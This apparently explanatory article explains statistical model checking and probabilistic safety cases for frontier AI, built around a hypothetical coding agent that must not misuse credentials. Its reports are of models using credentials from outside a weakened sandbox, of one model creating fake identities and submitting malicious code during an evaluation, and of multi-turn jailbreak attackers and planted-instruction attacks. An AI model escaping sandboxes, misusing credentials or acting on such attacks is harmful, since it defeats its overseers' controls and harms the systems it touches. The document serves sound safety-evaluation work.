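# Statistical model checking as a basis for probabilistic safety cases for frontier AI

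## What statistical model checking and safety cases are

Statistical model checking is a method for deciding whether a system that behaves partly at random breaks a rule more often than is tolerable. A tester runs the system many times, records whether each run kept the rule, and applies a statistical test to the results. Computer scientists developed the method in the early 2000s for systems too large to analyse exactly. In a safety case, a developer argues step by step, from evidence, that the risks of using a system for a particular purpose are acceptably low. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants and other hazardous installations for decades. Since 2024, researchers, governments and some developers have taken up the idea for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Statistical model checking is one way to get the evidence a safety case needs.

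Suppose a company wants to let a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs software, work unattended in its code repositories. The agent must not use passwords, access keys or other credentials that nobody gave it.

### Model checking, exact and statistical

Ordinary model checking starts from a mathematical model that lists the states a system can be in and the moves between them. For a lift, a state might record where the car is, whether it is moving and whether the doors are open. The engineer writes the property to be checked in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens always, eventually or until something else happens. One such property is that the doors are never open while the car is moving. A program then searches every state the system can reach. If a state violates the property, the program returns the path that leads there. If none does, the property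 holds in the model with no statistical uncertainty. The method scales badly because each added component multiplies the number of states. A model with a few dozen interacting parts can have more states than any computer can store.

Many systems can't be guaranteed never to fail, because messages get lost and parts wear out, but we can ask how often they fail. Probabilistic model checking therefore attaches a probability to each move and calculates the probability that a run violates the property. Suppose a device sends a message. Each attempt delivers the message with probability 0.90, corrupts it with probability 0.01, and loses it with probability 0.09, in which case the device tries again. If x is the probability that the message is eventually corrupted, then x = 0.01 + 0.09x, because the device starts over after a loss. So x is about 0.011. A realistic model produces an equation like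 this for each state, and a program solves them together. The program still has to store some representation of the whole state space.

In 2002 Younes and Simmons, in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*, replaced the calculation with sampling. Their procedure needs only a way to generate sample executions of the system, or runs. Each run either satisfies the property or violates it. A statistical test then uses the counts to decide whether the system violates the property more often than a tolerated rate. The user sets beforehand how often each kind of wrong verdict may occur. Engineers had long simulated systems, but Agha and Palmskog (2018) point out in *A survey of statistical model checking* that engineers had not traditionally used simulation to reason about formal specifications.

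*Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking* (Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues, 2004) compared sampling with exact checking on a textbook puzzle in which philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and a philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. The property checked was that whenever a philosopher is hungry, some philosopher eventually eats. With three philosophers the model has 770 states, and the exact checker PRISM finished in under half a second, while the sampling tool took 35 seconds. With 25 philosophers there are about 10²⁴ states, and PRISM took 2,470 seconds while the sampler took 531. From 30 philosophers on, PRISM ran out of memory, but the sampler got as far as 100 philosophers, in 8,364 seconds. The number of runs stayed the same, about 950,000 by the paper's formula, because it depends on the accuracy the user wants, not on the number of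 states. Each run took more work as the model grew. PRISM now offers sampling too, and the *Statistical Model Checking* page of its manual recommends it for very large models on which the normal calculation is infeasible.

*Statistical Model Checking*, a short survey by Legay and Delahaye (2010), describes the method's advantages and limits. The system only has to be executable, so the method works even on systems with infinitely many states, and many machines can share the runs. However, the result carries only a probabilistic guarantee, high accuracy takes a great many runs, and the test works poorly when the true probability is very close to the threshold. Legay and Delahaye add that the system must be purely probabilistic, because sampling cannot resolve choices that have no assigned probability. This restriction matters for any system with users. What a user asks the coding agent to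 do is such a choice, so the frequency of a behavior is undefined until the tester specifies a distribution of tasks and environments.

In their survey, Legay and Delahaye call a system "black-box" when the tester has only a fixed set of past runs, and "white-box" when the tester can produce as many runs as needed. A language model behind a company's interface is white-box in this sense, although most AI researchers would call it a black box.

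A large part of statistical model checking's appeal for language models is that it needs only sample runs of the system. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on all the text so far, so the state of the process is the whole text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, five tokens can form more than 10²² different strings, and a coding session may run to many thousands of tokens, including file contents and program output. Listing all the possible states is impractical, but anyone with access to the agent can start a session and observe what happens.

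Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, used exact model checking on Mistral-7B, a small open model. They gave it the words "The player won because" and calculated the probability that the next five tokens would lean towards male terms. To keep the calculation manageable, they followed only the most likely tokens at each step, until these covered 80% of the probability or numbered 15, and treated all others as dead ends. This still gave about 255,000 states and took about 13 hours, whereas sampling five tokens takes a moment. The answer, 0.0365, is also exact only for the trimmed process, while sampling needs no trimming. If the trimming drops a fifth of the probability at each of five steps, about two-thirds of what the model might write, weighted by probability, lies outside the calculation, and the cap of 15 can push that share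 higher.

Sampling does take time for every run. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) describes applying a statistical model checker to a simulated population, once in its original form and once with a language model in the loop. Twenty runs were enough in both cases for the modest accuracy required, and the statistical method needed no change. The twenty runs took about 2 seconds for the original and 8,917 seconds with the language model, or about seven minutes a run. At that pace, the 950,000 runs of the philosophers' experiment would take one machine about 13 years. Researchers already apply statistical bounds of this family to AI agents. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many failed attempts at the stages of a dangerous task would support the claim that an agent will rarely complete the whole task.

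### Safety cases

A statistical verdict covers one property under one distribution of tasks. Before the company deploys the coding agent in its repositories, someone has to argue in a safety case that credential misuse is the risk to worry about and that the test tasks resemble the real ones.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For the coding agent, the objective might be that unattended work in the repositories poses no unacceptable risk to the company. The argument consists of smaller claims, for instance that the agent misuses credentials in at most 1 session in 1,000 and that the company can undo the damage from any single misuse, and the reasons these claims together are enough to establish the objective. The evidence is anything that bears on the claims, such as test records, network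 designs and access logs. The scope limits the case to one version of the agent, with certain tools, in certain repositories, so the case may no longer hold if the tools change.

A safety case differs from an ordinary test report in two ways. It must show that the system is safe enough, so a list of good practices the developer followed is not a safety case. The developer also bears the burden of proof. Buhl and colleagues assume that the system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. Typically the developer writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and a board or a regulator then decides.

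Safety cases are older than computer-controlled machinery in most of the industries that use them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, assurance had traditionally meant that a product followed specific design rules. According to Buhl and colleagues, accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to question this approach, because a developer could follow every rule without considering the safety of the whole system. With safety cases, developers could choose their own methods but had to justify the result. The practice later spread to defence, aerospace, cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Most practitioners think safety cases make systems safer, but there is little empirical evidence that they do, and the method has critics in both engineering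 and AI.

Researchers began proposing safety cases for frontier AI in 2024. Clymer and colleagues, as quoted by Feakins and colleagues, described a safety case as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting, and they supported applying the method to AI by pointing to its use in six British industries. Buhl and colleagues made a similar proposal the same year, with more attention to company and government decisions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, announced that it would sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed at the time. It chose to write sketches because it did not think anyone could yet write a full safety case for risks such as loss of control over a highly autonomous model, and it hoped that detailed outlines would show which evidence was missing.

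Developers have written safety cases into their policies to different degrees. In February 2025 Google DeepMind committed to developing a safety case for models with certain dangerous capabilities and to making those models generally available only after a corporate governance body had approved it. In September 2025 it extended the practice to large-scale internal use of models with advanced abilities in machine learning research. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) uses a "supplemental safety case" to inform the assessment of remaining risk whenever a model reaches a critical capability level, meaning a level at which the model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions. The criteria for accepting the remaining risk are qualitative, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.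 A statistical result could inform these assessments, but the general criteria do not specify a tolerated failure rate to test against.

Anthropic, by contrast, has moved away from the language of safety cases. Its earlier policy required an "affirmative case" about the risks from misaligned models, those that pursue goals their developers did not intend, once a model crossed a set threshold of ability in AI research. A rewrite in February 2026 introduced Risk Reports, which describe its models' capabilities, how they might cause harm, the precautions in place and the overall level of risk. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from July, places arguments that make a "strong case for safety" among its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following on its own. A Risk Report serves many of the same purposes as a safety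 case, but Anthropic also uses it to explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks, whereas a safety case in the older sense has to show that the risk itself is acceptable.

### Failure probability, confidence level and degree of belief

In a safety case that uses a statistical test, "confidence" can mean the test's confidence level or how confident we are in the safety case's conclusion. Those two numbers and the probability that the agent misbehaves could each be taken as an answer to "how safe is it?". The coding agent example shows how much these three numbers can differ.

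The *failure probability* is the chance that the agent uses a credential nobody gave it during one session drawn at random from a stated distribution of tasks and environments. Suppose the true value is 1 in 10,000. Nobody at the company knows this, and they have only decided to tolerate a failure probability of up to 1 in 1,000.

The *confidence level* is a property of the test procedure. Suppose the company will run 3,000 independent test sessions and clear the agent only if none contains a violation. An agent that fails in exactly 1 session in 1,000 passes all 3,000 with probability 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and a worse agent passes less often. The procedure therefore clears an unacceptable agent at most about 5% of the time. If α is this limit on false clearance, the confidence level is 1 − α, here 95%. (Younes and Simmons use α for the opposite mistake, rejecting an acceptable system,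 so anyone who compares formulas should check which is meant.) The company can calculate the confidence level before testing starts, and it doesn't depend on how good the agent is.

In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) call a procedure sound if, over many repetitions, the share of correct results would be at least the confidence level, whatever the true failure probability. They found that many statistical model checking tools give wrong results more often than their stated confidence levels allow. One cause is the standard textbook interval for a proportion. With 50 runs and a stated confidence level of 90%, the interval contains the true probability less than 90% of the time for many values of that probability.

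A *degree of belief* belongs to a person, or to a statistical model that stands in for one. After 3,000 clean sessions, how sure should a reviewer be that the agent is acceptable? That depends on what the reviewer thought beforehand. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose there are only two kinds of agent. Good ones fail in 1 session in 10,000 and pass the test with probability 0.74. Bad ones fail in just over 1 in 1,000 and pass with probability 0.05. A sceptical reviewer starts with a 10% belief that the agent is good. By Bayes' rule, the belief after a pass is

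0.10 × 0.74 / (0.10 × 0.74 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.62.

A colleague who starts with a 90% probability that the agent is acceptable ends at about 99%. The two of them used the same record of the same agent, from a procedure with the same 95% confidence level, and neither made a mistake. The 95% is therefore not the probability that this agent is acceptable. Calculating that probability requires a prior assumption, however carefully the test is run.

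Even specialists can easily make this mistake. Younes and Simmons first state their error limits correctly, as the probability of a wrong verdict given how the system really is. In the next subsection they reverse them, giving the probability that the system is a certain way given the verdict. These probabilities are very different in the coding example, where a bad agent passes 5% of the time, but the sceptical reviewer should still assign a 38% probability that an agent that has passed is bad. The mistake does not affect the test itself, and Younes states the limits correctly in *Acceptance Sampling and Its Use in Probabilistic Verification*.

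In safety cases, "confidence" usually means degree of belief. In an illustrative outline, Buhl and colleagues set the threshold for unacceptable risk at a probability of 10⁻⁷ per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. They separately ask the developer to explain how confident it is that each claim is true. The threshold is a limit on a failure probability, although over a year instead of a session. A statistician's 95% is a third quantity, which describes the test and enters the case as part of the evidence for a claim. So when a developer writes that it is "95% confident" that an agent is acceptable, a reviewer has to find out whether the figure describes the test or the developer's opinion.

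## Turning a safety claim into a property that can be tested

Two people can agree that "the agent does not misuse access" and still disagree about what would refute it. One of them may think that trying a stolen key counts as misuse even if the server rejects it, and the other may not. One may accept a single misuse in a million sessions and the other none. A statistical test can't settle these disagreements, because all it takes from each run is a yes or a no. The tester has to settle them beforehand, and the claim then takes the form

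P(violation within the limit) ≤ θ.

The probability is over runs drawn from the test distribution, the limit is the maximum length of a run, and θ is the tolerated failure rate. Computer scientists usually state the same requirement as a minimum probability of success. In Legay and Delahaye's notation, θ is that minimum, and P≥θ(φ) means that a run satisfies the property φ with probability at least θ, so a tolerated failure rate of 0.001 becomes P≥0.999(φ).

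Developers already publish similar figures. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment). Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5. These figures are useful for comparing the models, but to base a claim about an agent at work on the 3.1%, a reader would also need to know how the testers chose the scenarios, how long each one ran and what counted as use.

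### What the tester has to fix

The system under test is one version of a model with particular sampling settings. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 differ more than tenfold in the figures above, so a result for one version is weak evidence about the next. Temperature, one of the sampling settings, controls how strongly the model favors its most likely tokens. At temperature 1 the model samples from its unmodified distribution, and at lower temperatures it picks unlikely tokens even less often. A violation that starts with an unlikely token may almost disappear at a low temperature and return when a customer raises the temperature.

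The system also includes the scaffold, the software that passes instructions to the model, runs its commands and returns the results. A stolen cloud key is of little use to an agent without network access. If the scaffold asks a person to approve each command, that person will stop some violations, so a company that later removes the approval step is deploying a different system.

Testers next have to define the test distribution by deciding how often each task and each environment comes up. A list of 500 tasks doesn't specify these frequencies. Suppose an agent uses a stray credential in 1% of the sessions where it could find one. Its failure probability is 0.001 if one repository in ten contains a stray credential, but 0.01 if the testers plant one in every repository. Either choice can be reasonable, but the two probabilities measure different things, and both may differ from the failure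 probability in deployment.

The unit and length of a run affect the failure probability but are easy to overlook. In a document covering Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that one group of unwanted behaviors occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. If a completion is a single response and a session contains 200 of them, a rate just under that figure could mean that almost 2% of sessions contain one bad response each, or that about 0.01% of sessions contain only bad responses. Raising the step limit for a run makes testing more expensive and cannot lower the failure probability, since any run with a violation in its first 200 steps also has one in its first 1,000.

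The rule for deciding whether a run violates the safety claim has to give an answer for every possible run. Such rules are hard to write, and language models can't yet write them reliably. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of language model agents. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Incorrect translations are often well formed, so a program will accept them and check the wrong property. The result may not hold for other benchmarks or formal languages, and the review gives most of the field's main claims its lowest rating for certainty.

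Statistics can't determine θ. If the company runs 2,000 sessions a day, a tolerated rate of 1 in 1,000 permits two misuses of credentials a day on average. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a misuse does and how quickly the company can undo it.

### Properties with a time limit

Temporal logic provides a compact way to write the rule. Let m be true at any step where the agent uses a credential that nobody gave it. The property "never within 200 steps" is

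G≤200 ¬m,

where G means "always" and ¬ means "not". A violation is then F≤200 m, where F means "eventually". A program can check this from a session's log. It reads one step at a time, reports a violation at the first m, and reports that the property holds if it reaches the end of the session or step 200 without one. Legay and Delahaye call a property bounded if a run of finite length decides it, and they consider such properties sufficient for many practical applications.

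Some rules concern order. For these there is the operator U, "until". As Das and Prabhakar (2022), in *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking for Multi-agent Systems using HyperPCTL*, define it, φ₁ U≤k φ₂ holds if φ₂ is true at some step i ≤ k and φ₁ is true at every step before i. Suppose the company wants the agent not to release code until a person approves. An engineer might write

¬release U≤200 approve.

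This formula is wrong because "until" requires the approval to happen. A session in which the agent corrects a typo, releases nothing and never asks for approval would violate it. The engineer has to add an alternative, that the agent releases nothing in all 200 steps. Mistakes like this are a good reason to try a formula on a few dozen hand-labelled sessions before running thousands.

Without a time limit, a finite run without misuse can't establish that the agent would never have misused a credential later. Legay and Delahaye describe two ways to test an unbounded "until". One adds extra probabilities to the model and is extremely slow, and the other uses a faster technique called perfect simulation. There is little reason to try either on the coding agent, because the unbounded claim would be false of almost any agent. If each step carried a fixed chance of misuse, even one in a billion,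 the agent would eventually misuse a credential with probability 1. The company is better off choosing a time limit and ending sessions when they reach it.

Nested properties contain one probability inside another. For example, the company might want at least 99.9% of sessions never to reach a point from which the chance of misuse in the next 20 steps exceeds 5%. The tester can't tell from a single log whether a session satisfies this. At each step, the tester would have to restart the agent from that point many times and run a second test on the continuations. With 300 continuations at each of 200 steps, one session needs 60,000 continuations, and 3,000 sessions need 180 million. The inner tests sometimes give wrong answers, and the outer test has to allow for that. According to Legay and Delahaye, the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of tests, and the known methods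 require the system's next state to depend only on its current one. An agent meets this condition if the "state" includes the whole transcript and everything on the machine, so the tester must be able to copy both. Das and Prabhakar save some work by starting an inner test only when the outer result depends on it.

Other properties compare runs, so no single session can satisfy or violate them. One example is "The agent is no more likely to misuse credentials when it believes nobody is watching." Testing it requires two sets of sessions and a statistical test on the difference between two probabilities. The logic that Das and Prabhakar use can express such comparisons. They apply it to robots wandering on a grid, asking, for instance, how likely two robots are to collide within a finite number of steps.

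Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies, of which 13 mainly use temporal logic and only one mainly uses probabilistic models. Researchers have paid far more attention to what agents must never do than to how often agents do those things.

### The coding agent's specification

A full specification for the invented coding agent might look like this.

| Item | Choice |
|---|---|
| Model | One fixed version and system prompt, at temperature 1 |
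| Scaffold and tools | Command line, file editor and internal network; no human approval; no memory between sessions |
| Tasks | Drawn at random, with equal probability, from last year's 12,000 completed work tickets, using the ticket's own wording |
| Environment | A fresh copy of the ticket's repository, with its real credentials replaced by working dummies in the same places |
| Run | One session, from the first instruction until the agent stops or has taken 200 steps; a step is one tool call and its result |
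| Granted credentials | Those on a list attached to the ticket before the session starts |
| Violation (m) | The agent submits a credential that is not on the list to any program or service that checks credentials |
| Tolerated rate | θ = 0.001 per session |

The claim to test is P(F≤200 m) ≤ 0.001.

Some of these choices are debatable. Under this rule, a rejected attempt is a violation, because a key that fails in the test environment might work elsewhere. Reading a password is not a violation, because an agent that searches a repository can hardly avoid it. A company worried about leaks would want a second property to cover reading. If someone has left a note in the repository offering a test key to everyone, an agent that uses the key commits a violation unless the key is on the list. Some engineers will find this too strict, and they should object before the test, while the list can still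 be changed.

The tester must also count every session that starts. If a log breaks off, the cautious choice is to treat the session as a violation. This protects against false clearance, but the test equipment then has to fail in well under 1 session in 1,000. *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (D'Argenio, Legay and colleagues, 2014) warns of a related bias when several machines share the work. Runs that satisfy a property generally take a different time from runs that don't, so a tester who uses the first 3,000 sessions to finish will have too many of whichever kind is faster.

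An agent that refuses every task satisfies this property in every session, so the company should also report how much work the agent completes. Dantas and colleagues recommend the safe success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly and without a violation. In one study they cite, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.

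### Harms with no testable property

Some harms don't occur within a single run. For example, programmers who rely on coding agents may gradually lose the ability to check the agents' work, and a reviewer could not find this harm in any one session log. Treating ten years of an industry as one run would not help, because nobody can sample 3,000 independent runs of that kind. Evidence about such harms has to come from surveys, economic data and comparisons between firms, and a safety case has to address them separately.

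Other harms would appear in a log but go undetected unless a rule checked for them. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that during an evaluation by AISI, the model created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub, a public site for sharing software. An agent that registers an account under an invented name chooses its own password, so a session like that could pass as clean if the company's rule covered only other people's credentials. The rule in the table would record the login as a credential violation, because the new password is not on the list, but it would miss the malicious code.

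The company can add properties as it learns of new hazards, but the result covers only the hazards on its list. If it clears the agent only when the agent passes every test, adding tests doesn't weaken the protection against false clearance. An agent that fails one of the properties can be cleared only if the test of that property gives a wrong result, so the chance of false clearance is no higher than the largest limit set for any single test, as Legay and Delahaye note. False refusals do become more likely, because each extra test is another chance to reject a good agent.

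### Choices without probabilities

When a language model picks its next token, each candidate has a probability, but there is no such probability for an attacker's next prompt, which the attacker chooses, perhaps after reading the last reply. Computer scientists call such a choice nondeterministic. Here this means that the formal model of the system lists the options without assigning them probabilities, not that the choice is random.

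The standard model for a mixture of both kinds is the Markov decision process. In each state someone or something chooses an action, and the action determines the probabilities of the next state. A rule for making all the choices is called a scheduler, and *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking* (2008) gives "strategies, adversaries, or policies" as other names for it. Once a scheduler is fixed, only random choices remain and the failure probability is well defined. Until then, the failure probability can only be given as a range, from the lowest to the highest under any scheduler.

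D'Argenio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a computer virus that must get through a layer of barrier machines to reach its target. If the virus spreads at random, the target has a certain probability of infection. If the virus can choose which machine to infect next, the probability may be close to 1 or very low, depending on its choices. The random model can miss both extremes.

Plain statistical model checking needs a purely probabilistic system. If some choices have no assigned probabilities, the simulator has to make them in some way, and its results hold only for that way of making them.

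Suppose a tester draws from 10,000 possible prompts with equal probability, and the agent misuses a credential every time it receives one particular prompt and never otherwise. Its failure probability is 0.0001, a tenth of the tolerated rate, so it usually passes the test of 3,000 sessions. An attacker who knows that prompt succeeds every time. Limiting the average failure rate does limit failures on common prompts. If the average is at most 0.001, the agent can fail at most 10% of the time on a prompt that makes up 1% of the distribution. But it can fail every time on a prompt that makes up 0.1% or less, so attackers have good reason to search among rare prompts.

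The easiest remedy is to fix a distribution of prompts and claim only an average over it. The table does this for ordinary work tickets. The narrowest such distribution is a single prompt, which Gross and colleagues used in their study of exact model checking on small language models. They fixed the opening words, the number of new tokens, the temperature (at 1) and the program that scores each text. Besides the result for Mistral-7B, they calculated that a continuation of "The player won because" leans towards male terms with probability 0.0224 for Genstruct-7B, 0.0020 for Gemma-2B and 0.0003 for Llama-2-7B. They also calculated that five tokens generated after the opening words of *Lolita* would closely match the novel with probability 0.06 for Gemma-2B and 0.33 for the larger Gemma-7B.

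These numbers depend heavily on the prompt. When Gross and colleagues replaced "player" with "athlete" or "champ", male-leaning text became considerably more likely than with "contestant" or "jock". The calculation also treats the part that trimming leaves out as free of violations, so it can only underestimate the true probability, which is the wrong direction of error for a safety claim. On a two-token test with Gemma-2B, following at most 9 tokens per step gave 0.004, and raising the cap to 32,000 gave 0.005. Counting everything left out as a violation would give an upper limit, but if that part is about two-thirds of the probability, the limit for Mistral-7B is about 0.7. Two models, BERT and Gemma-7B, scored exactly zero on the male-leaning test, but Gross and colleagues note that neither produced useful output for that prompt, so they satisfied the property in the same way as an agent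 that refuses every task.

A second remedy is to fix an attacker model, a procedure that picks the attacker's moves with known probabilities. Attacker and system together are then purely probabilistic, so the ordinary test applies. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) did this for chatbots in *Quantifying Risks in Multi-turn Conversation with Large Language Models*. They took 68 harmful requests, 28 about chemical and biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime. They used language models to write related but less harmful questions, and kept 100 per request. They linked questions that were close in meaning but not nearly identical, forming a graph for a simulated attacker to move through. The property has the same form as the coding agent's. A conversation violates it if another model, GPT-4o, classifies any reply within the fixed number of turns as revealing the harmful content.

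Wang and colleagues tried four attackers. The first picks questions at random and sometimes adds a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around a model's refusals. The second follows links from question to question, and the third does the same but must end near the harmful request. The fourth adapts, favoring questions closer to the request after the model answers and questions further away after it refuses. The researchers sampled 50 conversations for each combination of attacker and request and computed a 95% confidence interval for the failure probability. The table gives the median lower and upper bounds of these intervals for the cybercrime requests.

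| Attacker | DeepSeek-R1 | gpt-oss-120b | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions with jailbreaks | 72.1–93.5% | 8.6–31.4% | 2.8–20.5% |
| Linked questions | 47.2–75.3% | 22.9–50.8% | 12.3–37.1% |
| Linked questions ending near the request | 54.3–81.3% | 30.9–59.7% | 19.5–46.7% |
| Adaptive | 54.3–81.3% | 31.8–60.7% | 19.5–46.7% |

The random attacker with jailbreaks did best of the four against DeepSeek-R1 and worst against the other two models. A developer who had tested gpt-oss-120b only against that attacker would have reported an interval that doesn't overlap with the adaptive attacker's. So the claim should specify the attacker model as well as θ, because the success rate measured for one attacker is not an upper bound for a better one. Wang and colleagues measure frequencies because they accept that, with so many possible conversations, at least one will probably defeat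 any given model. A sample of 50 conversations is too small to support a tolerated rate of 1 in 1,000, since the interval would extend to about 7% even if all 50 were clean.

The company could write a second, similar specification for its coding agent. In this one, an attacker plants instructions, generated by a stated procedure, in a file that the agent will read. The rest of the table stays the same.

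The most ambitious remedy is to search for the worst strategy. An attacker with 100 possible questions in each of five turns has 10¹⁰ fixed sequences to choose from. If the attacker can also react to whether the model answered or refused, there are 31 points at which to choose a question, and so 10⁶² strategies. D'Argenio and colleagues avoid listing the strategies by giving each one a number. At every choice, the program combines that number with the history of the run and uses the result to seed a random number generator, which picks the action. The same strategy therefore always makes the same choice after the same history, and the program can run it as often as the test requires without storing its choices.

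The more strategies are tested, the more likely it is that at least one estimate will be wrong by chance, so each strategy needs more runs. D'Argenio and colleagues calculate that estimating a probability to within 0.01 with 99% confidence takes 26,492 runs for one strategy. For 4,000 strategies, it takes 67,937 runs each, or about 270 million in all. In one case study, they cut the total to 1.2 million by giving every strategy a short trial and repeatedly dropping the less promising half. Those runs were fast simulations of a wireless network. If an agent session takes several minutes, even 1.2 million runs are out of reach for most agent developers.

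The larger difficulty is that the confidence level covers only the strategies in the sample. If one strategy in a million defeats the agent, 4,000 random draws will include such a strategy about 0.4% of the time. D'Argenio and colleagues found that good strategies were not rare in most of their standard examples, but in one their estimates missed the true extremes by more than the stated margin. Prompts that defeat a well-trained model are probably much rarer among random prompts than good strategies were in those examples, so human and automated attackers use more guided searches. A guided search is more likely to find such a prompt, but it doesn't show how many remain. For properties that compare runs, exact methods offer no general solution either. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (2020) proves that no algorithm can decide every case when strategies may be arbitrary.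 The problem becomes decidable if strategies can't use randomness or memory, but real attackers use both.

A search can therefore refute a worst-case claim much more easily than it can support one. If the company finds a strategy that makes the agent misuse credentials in more than 1 session in 1,000, and confirms this on fresh runs, it can reject the claim at the stated confidence level. If it finds none, it can claim P(F≤200 m) ≤ 0.001 only for the strategies it tested with enough runs.

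## Choosing the test and the number of runs

Once the company has fixed the property, the test distribution and the tolerated rate θ, it has to decide how many sessions to run and how many violations to accept. Both numbers depend on where the burden of proof lies. A statistical test starts from a hypothesis and rejects it only if the results would be improbable were it true. For a safety case, that hypothesis should be that the agent is unsafe, meaning that its violation rate p exceeds θ. The agent is then cleared only if the runs provide strong enough evidence against the hypothesis, and a test that is too small can't clear any agent. If the test instead started from the hypothesis that the agent is acceptable, less testing would make an unsafe agent more likely to pass. For example, an agent that misuses credentials in 1% of sessions gets through 20 sessions without a violation 82% of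 the time, and the company could then truthfully report that those sessions gave no reason to doubt the agent.

Software teams often have good reasons to start from the opposite hypothesis, that the agent meets its target. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a tool that does this when it reruns an agent after each change to its prompts, tools or model, to check whether the change made it worse. With this starting hypothesis, α limits false alarms and β limits the chance of passing a bad agent. In one example, the target is a 90% success rate, the margin is 10 percentage points and β is 10%. An agent with an 80% success rate can then pass up to 10% of the time, and one at 85% can pass more often. This may suit a team that changes its agent every day, but in a safety case the limit that matters would be β, not α.

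### When no failures are allowed

The simplest plan, like the earlier test of 3,000 sessions, is to run n sessions and clear the agent only if none contains a violation. If the sessions are independent, which is an assumption that needs its own checks, the chance of false clearance is at most (1 − θ)ⁿ. The company wants

(1 − θ)ⁿ ≤ α.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − θ), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

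n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − θ).

For α = 5% and θ = 1%, the right-hand side is 298.07, so the company needs 299 clean runs. For θ = 0.1%, it needs 2,995. At 95% confidence, the required number is approximately 3/θ. Raising confidence to 99% increases the numbers by about half, to 459 and 4,603, while each tenfold cut in θ multiplies them by about ten. Rates far below 0.1% therefore need other methods. No valid test can clear an agent on fewer runs than this formula gives, because a record with no failures is already the best possible result.

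Many test suites are much smaller. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) cites common advice that developers assemble 10 to 50 varied cases covering unusual situations and known ways of failing. If the cases were random draws and the agent passed them all, 10 cases would support only the claim that p is below 26%, and 50 cases that it is below 5.8%. Because the cases are hand-picked, the results don't justify even these limits, though such suites are still useful for finding faults.

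### Plans that allow a few failures

The 299-run rule can reject good agents. An agent that fails in only 0.1% of sessions, ten times better than required, has about a 26% chance of at least one violation in 299 sessions, which would lead the company to refuse it. One violation in 299 is also poor evidence that the agent fails too often, because it is consistent with failure probabilities from about 0.01% to 1.85%.

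To limit this second error, the company has to say how good an agent must be before a refusal counts as a mistake. Let that better rate be p₁ = 0.1%, and let the limit β on false refusal be 5%. The range between p₁ and θ is the indifference region, where the company accepts either verdict. Some gap is unavoidable because agents at 0.9999% and 1.0001% produce almost identical records, so no test of practical size could nearly always clear the first and refuse the second.

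A plan now consists of two numbers, the number of runs n and the largest acceptable number of violations c. The probability of at most c violations is

F(c; n, p) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to c,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k runs fail. The plan has to satisfy F(c; n, θ) ≤ α and F(c; n, p₁) ≥ 1 − β. To find it, the company can take c = 0, 1, 2 and so on, compute the smallest n that meets the first condition, and stop as soon as the second holds too. With θ = 1% and α = 5%, this gives the following.

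| Violations allowed | Runs needed | Chance of refusing an agent at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 25.9% |
| 1 | 473 | 8.2% |
| 2 | 628 | 2.6% |
| 3 | 773 | 0.8% |

The smallest plan that meets both limits has 628 runs and allows two violations. For the coding agent, with θ = 0.1% and p₁ = 0.01%, the corresponding plan has 6,294 runs and also allows two violations.

The choice of p₁ strongly affects the number of runs needed. If the company wanted to reliably clear agents at 0.5%, and not only those at 0.1%, it would need about 3,140 runs and could allow 22 violations. The statistics do not determine p₁. In automated driving, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) criticizes one proposed way of setting this rate as arbitrary and notes that the rate strongly affects the testing effort. A sensible choice is the failure rate that the developer expects,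 because a developer who expects 0.5% but plans for 0.1% will probably run a test that the agent fails.

The position of the indifference region also matters. Legay and Delahaye, like most writers on statistical model checking, centre it on the threshold, from θ − δ to θ + δ. An agent with p slightly above θ then falls inside the region, so the limit on false clearance doesn't apply to it. In the plans above, the region lies entirely on the safe side of θ, so the 5% limit covers every agent with p above 1%.

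### Exact bounds

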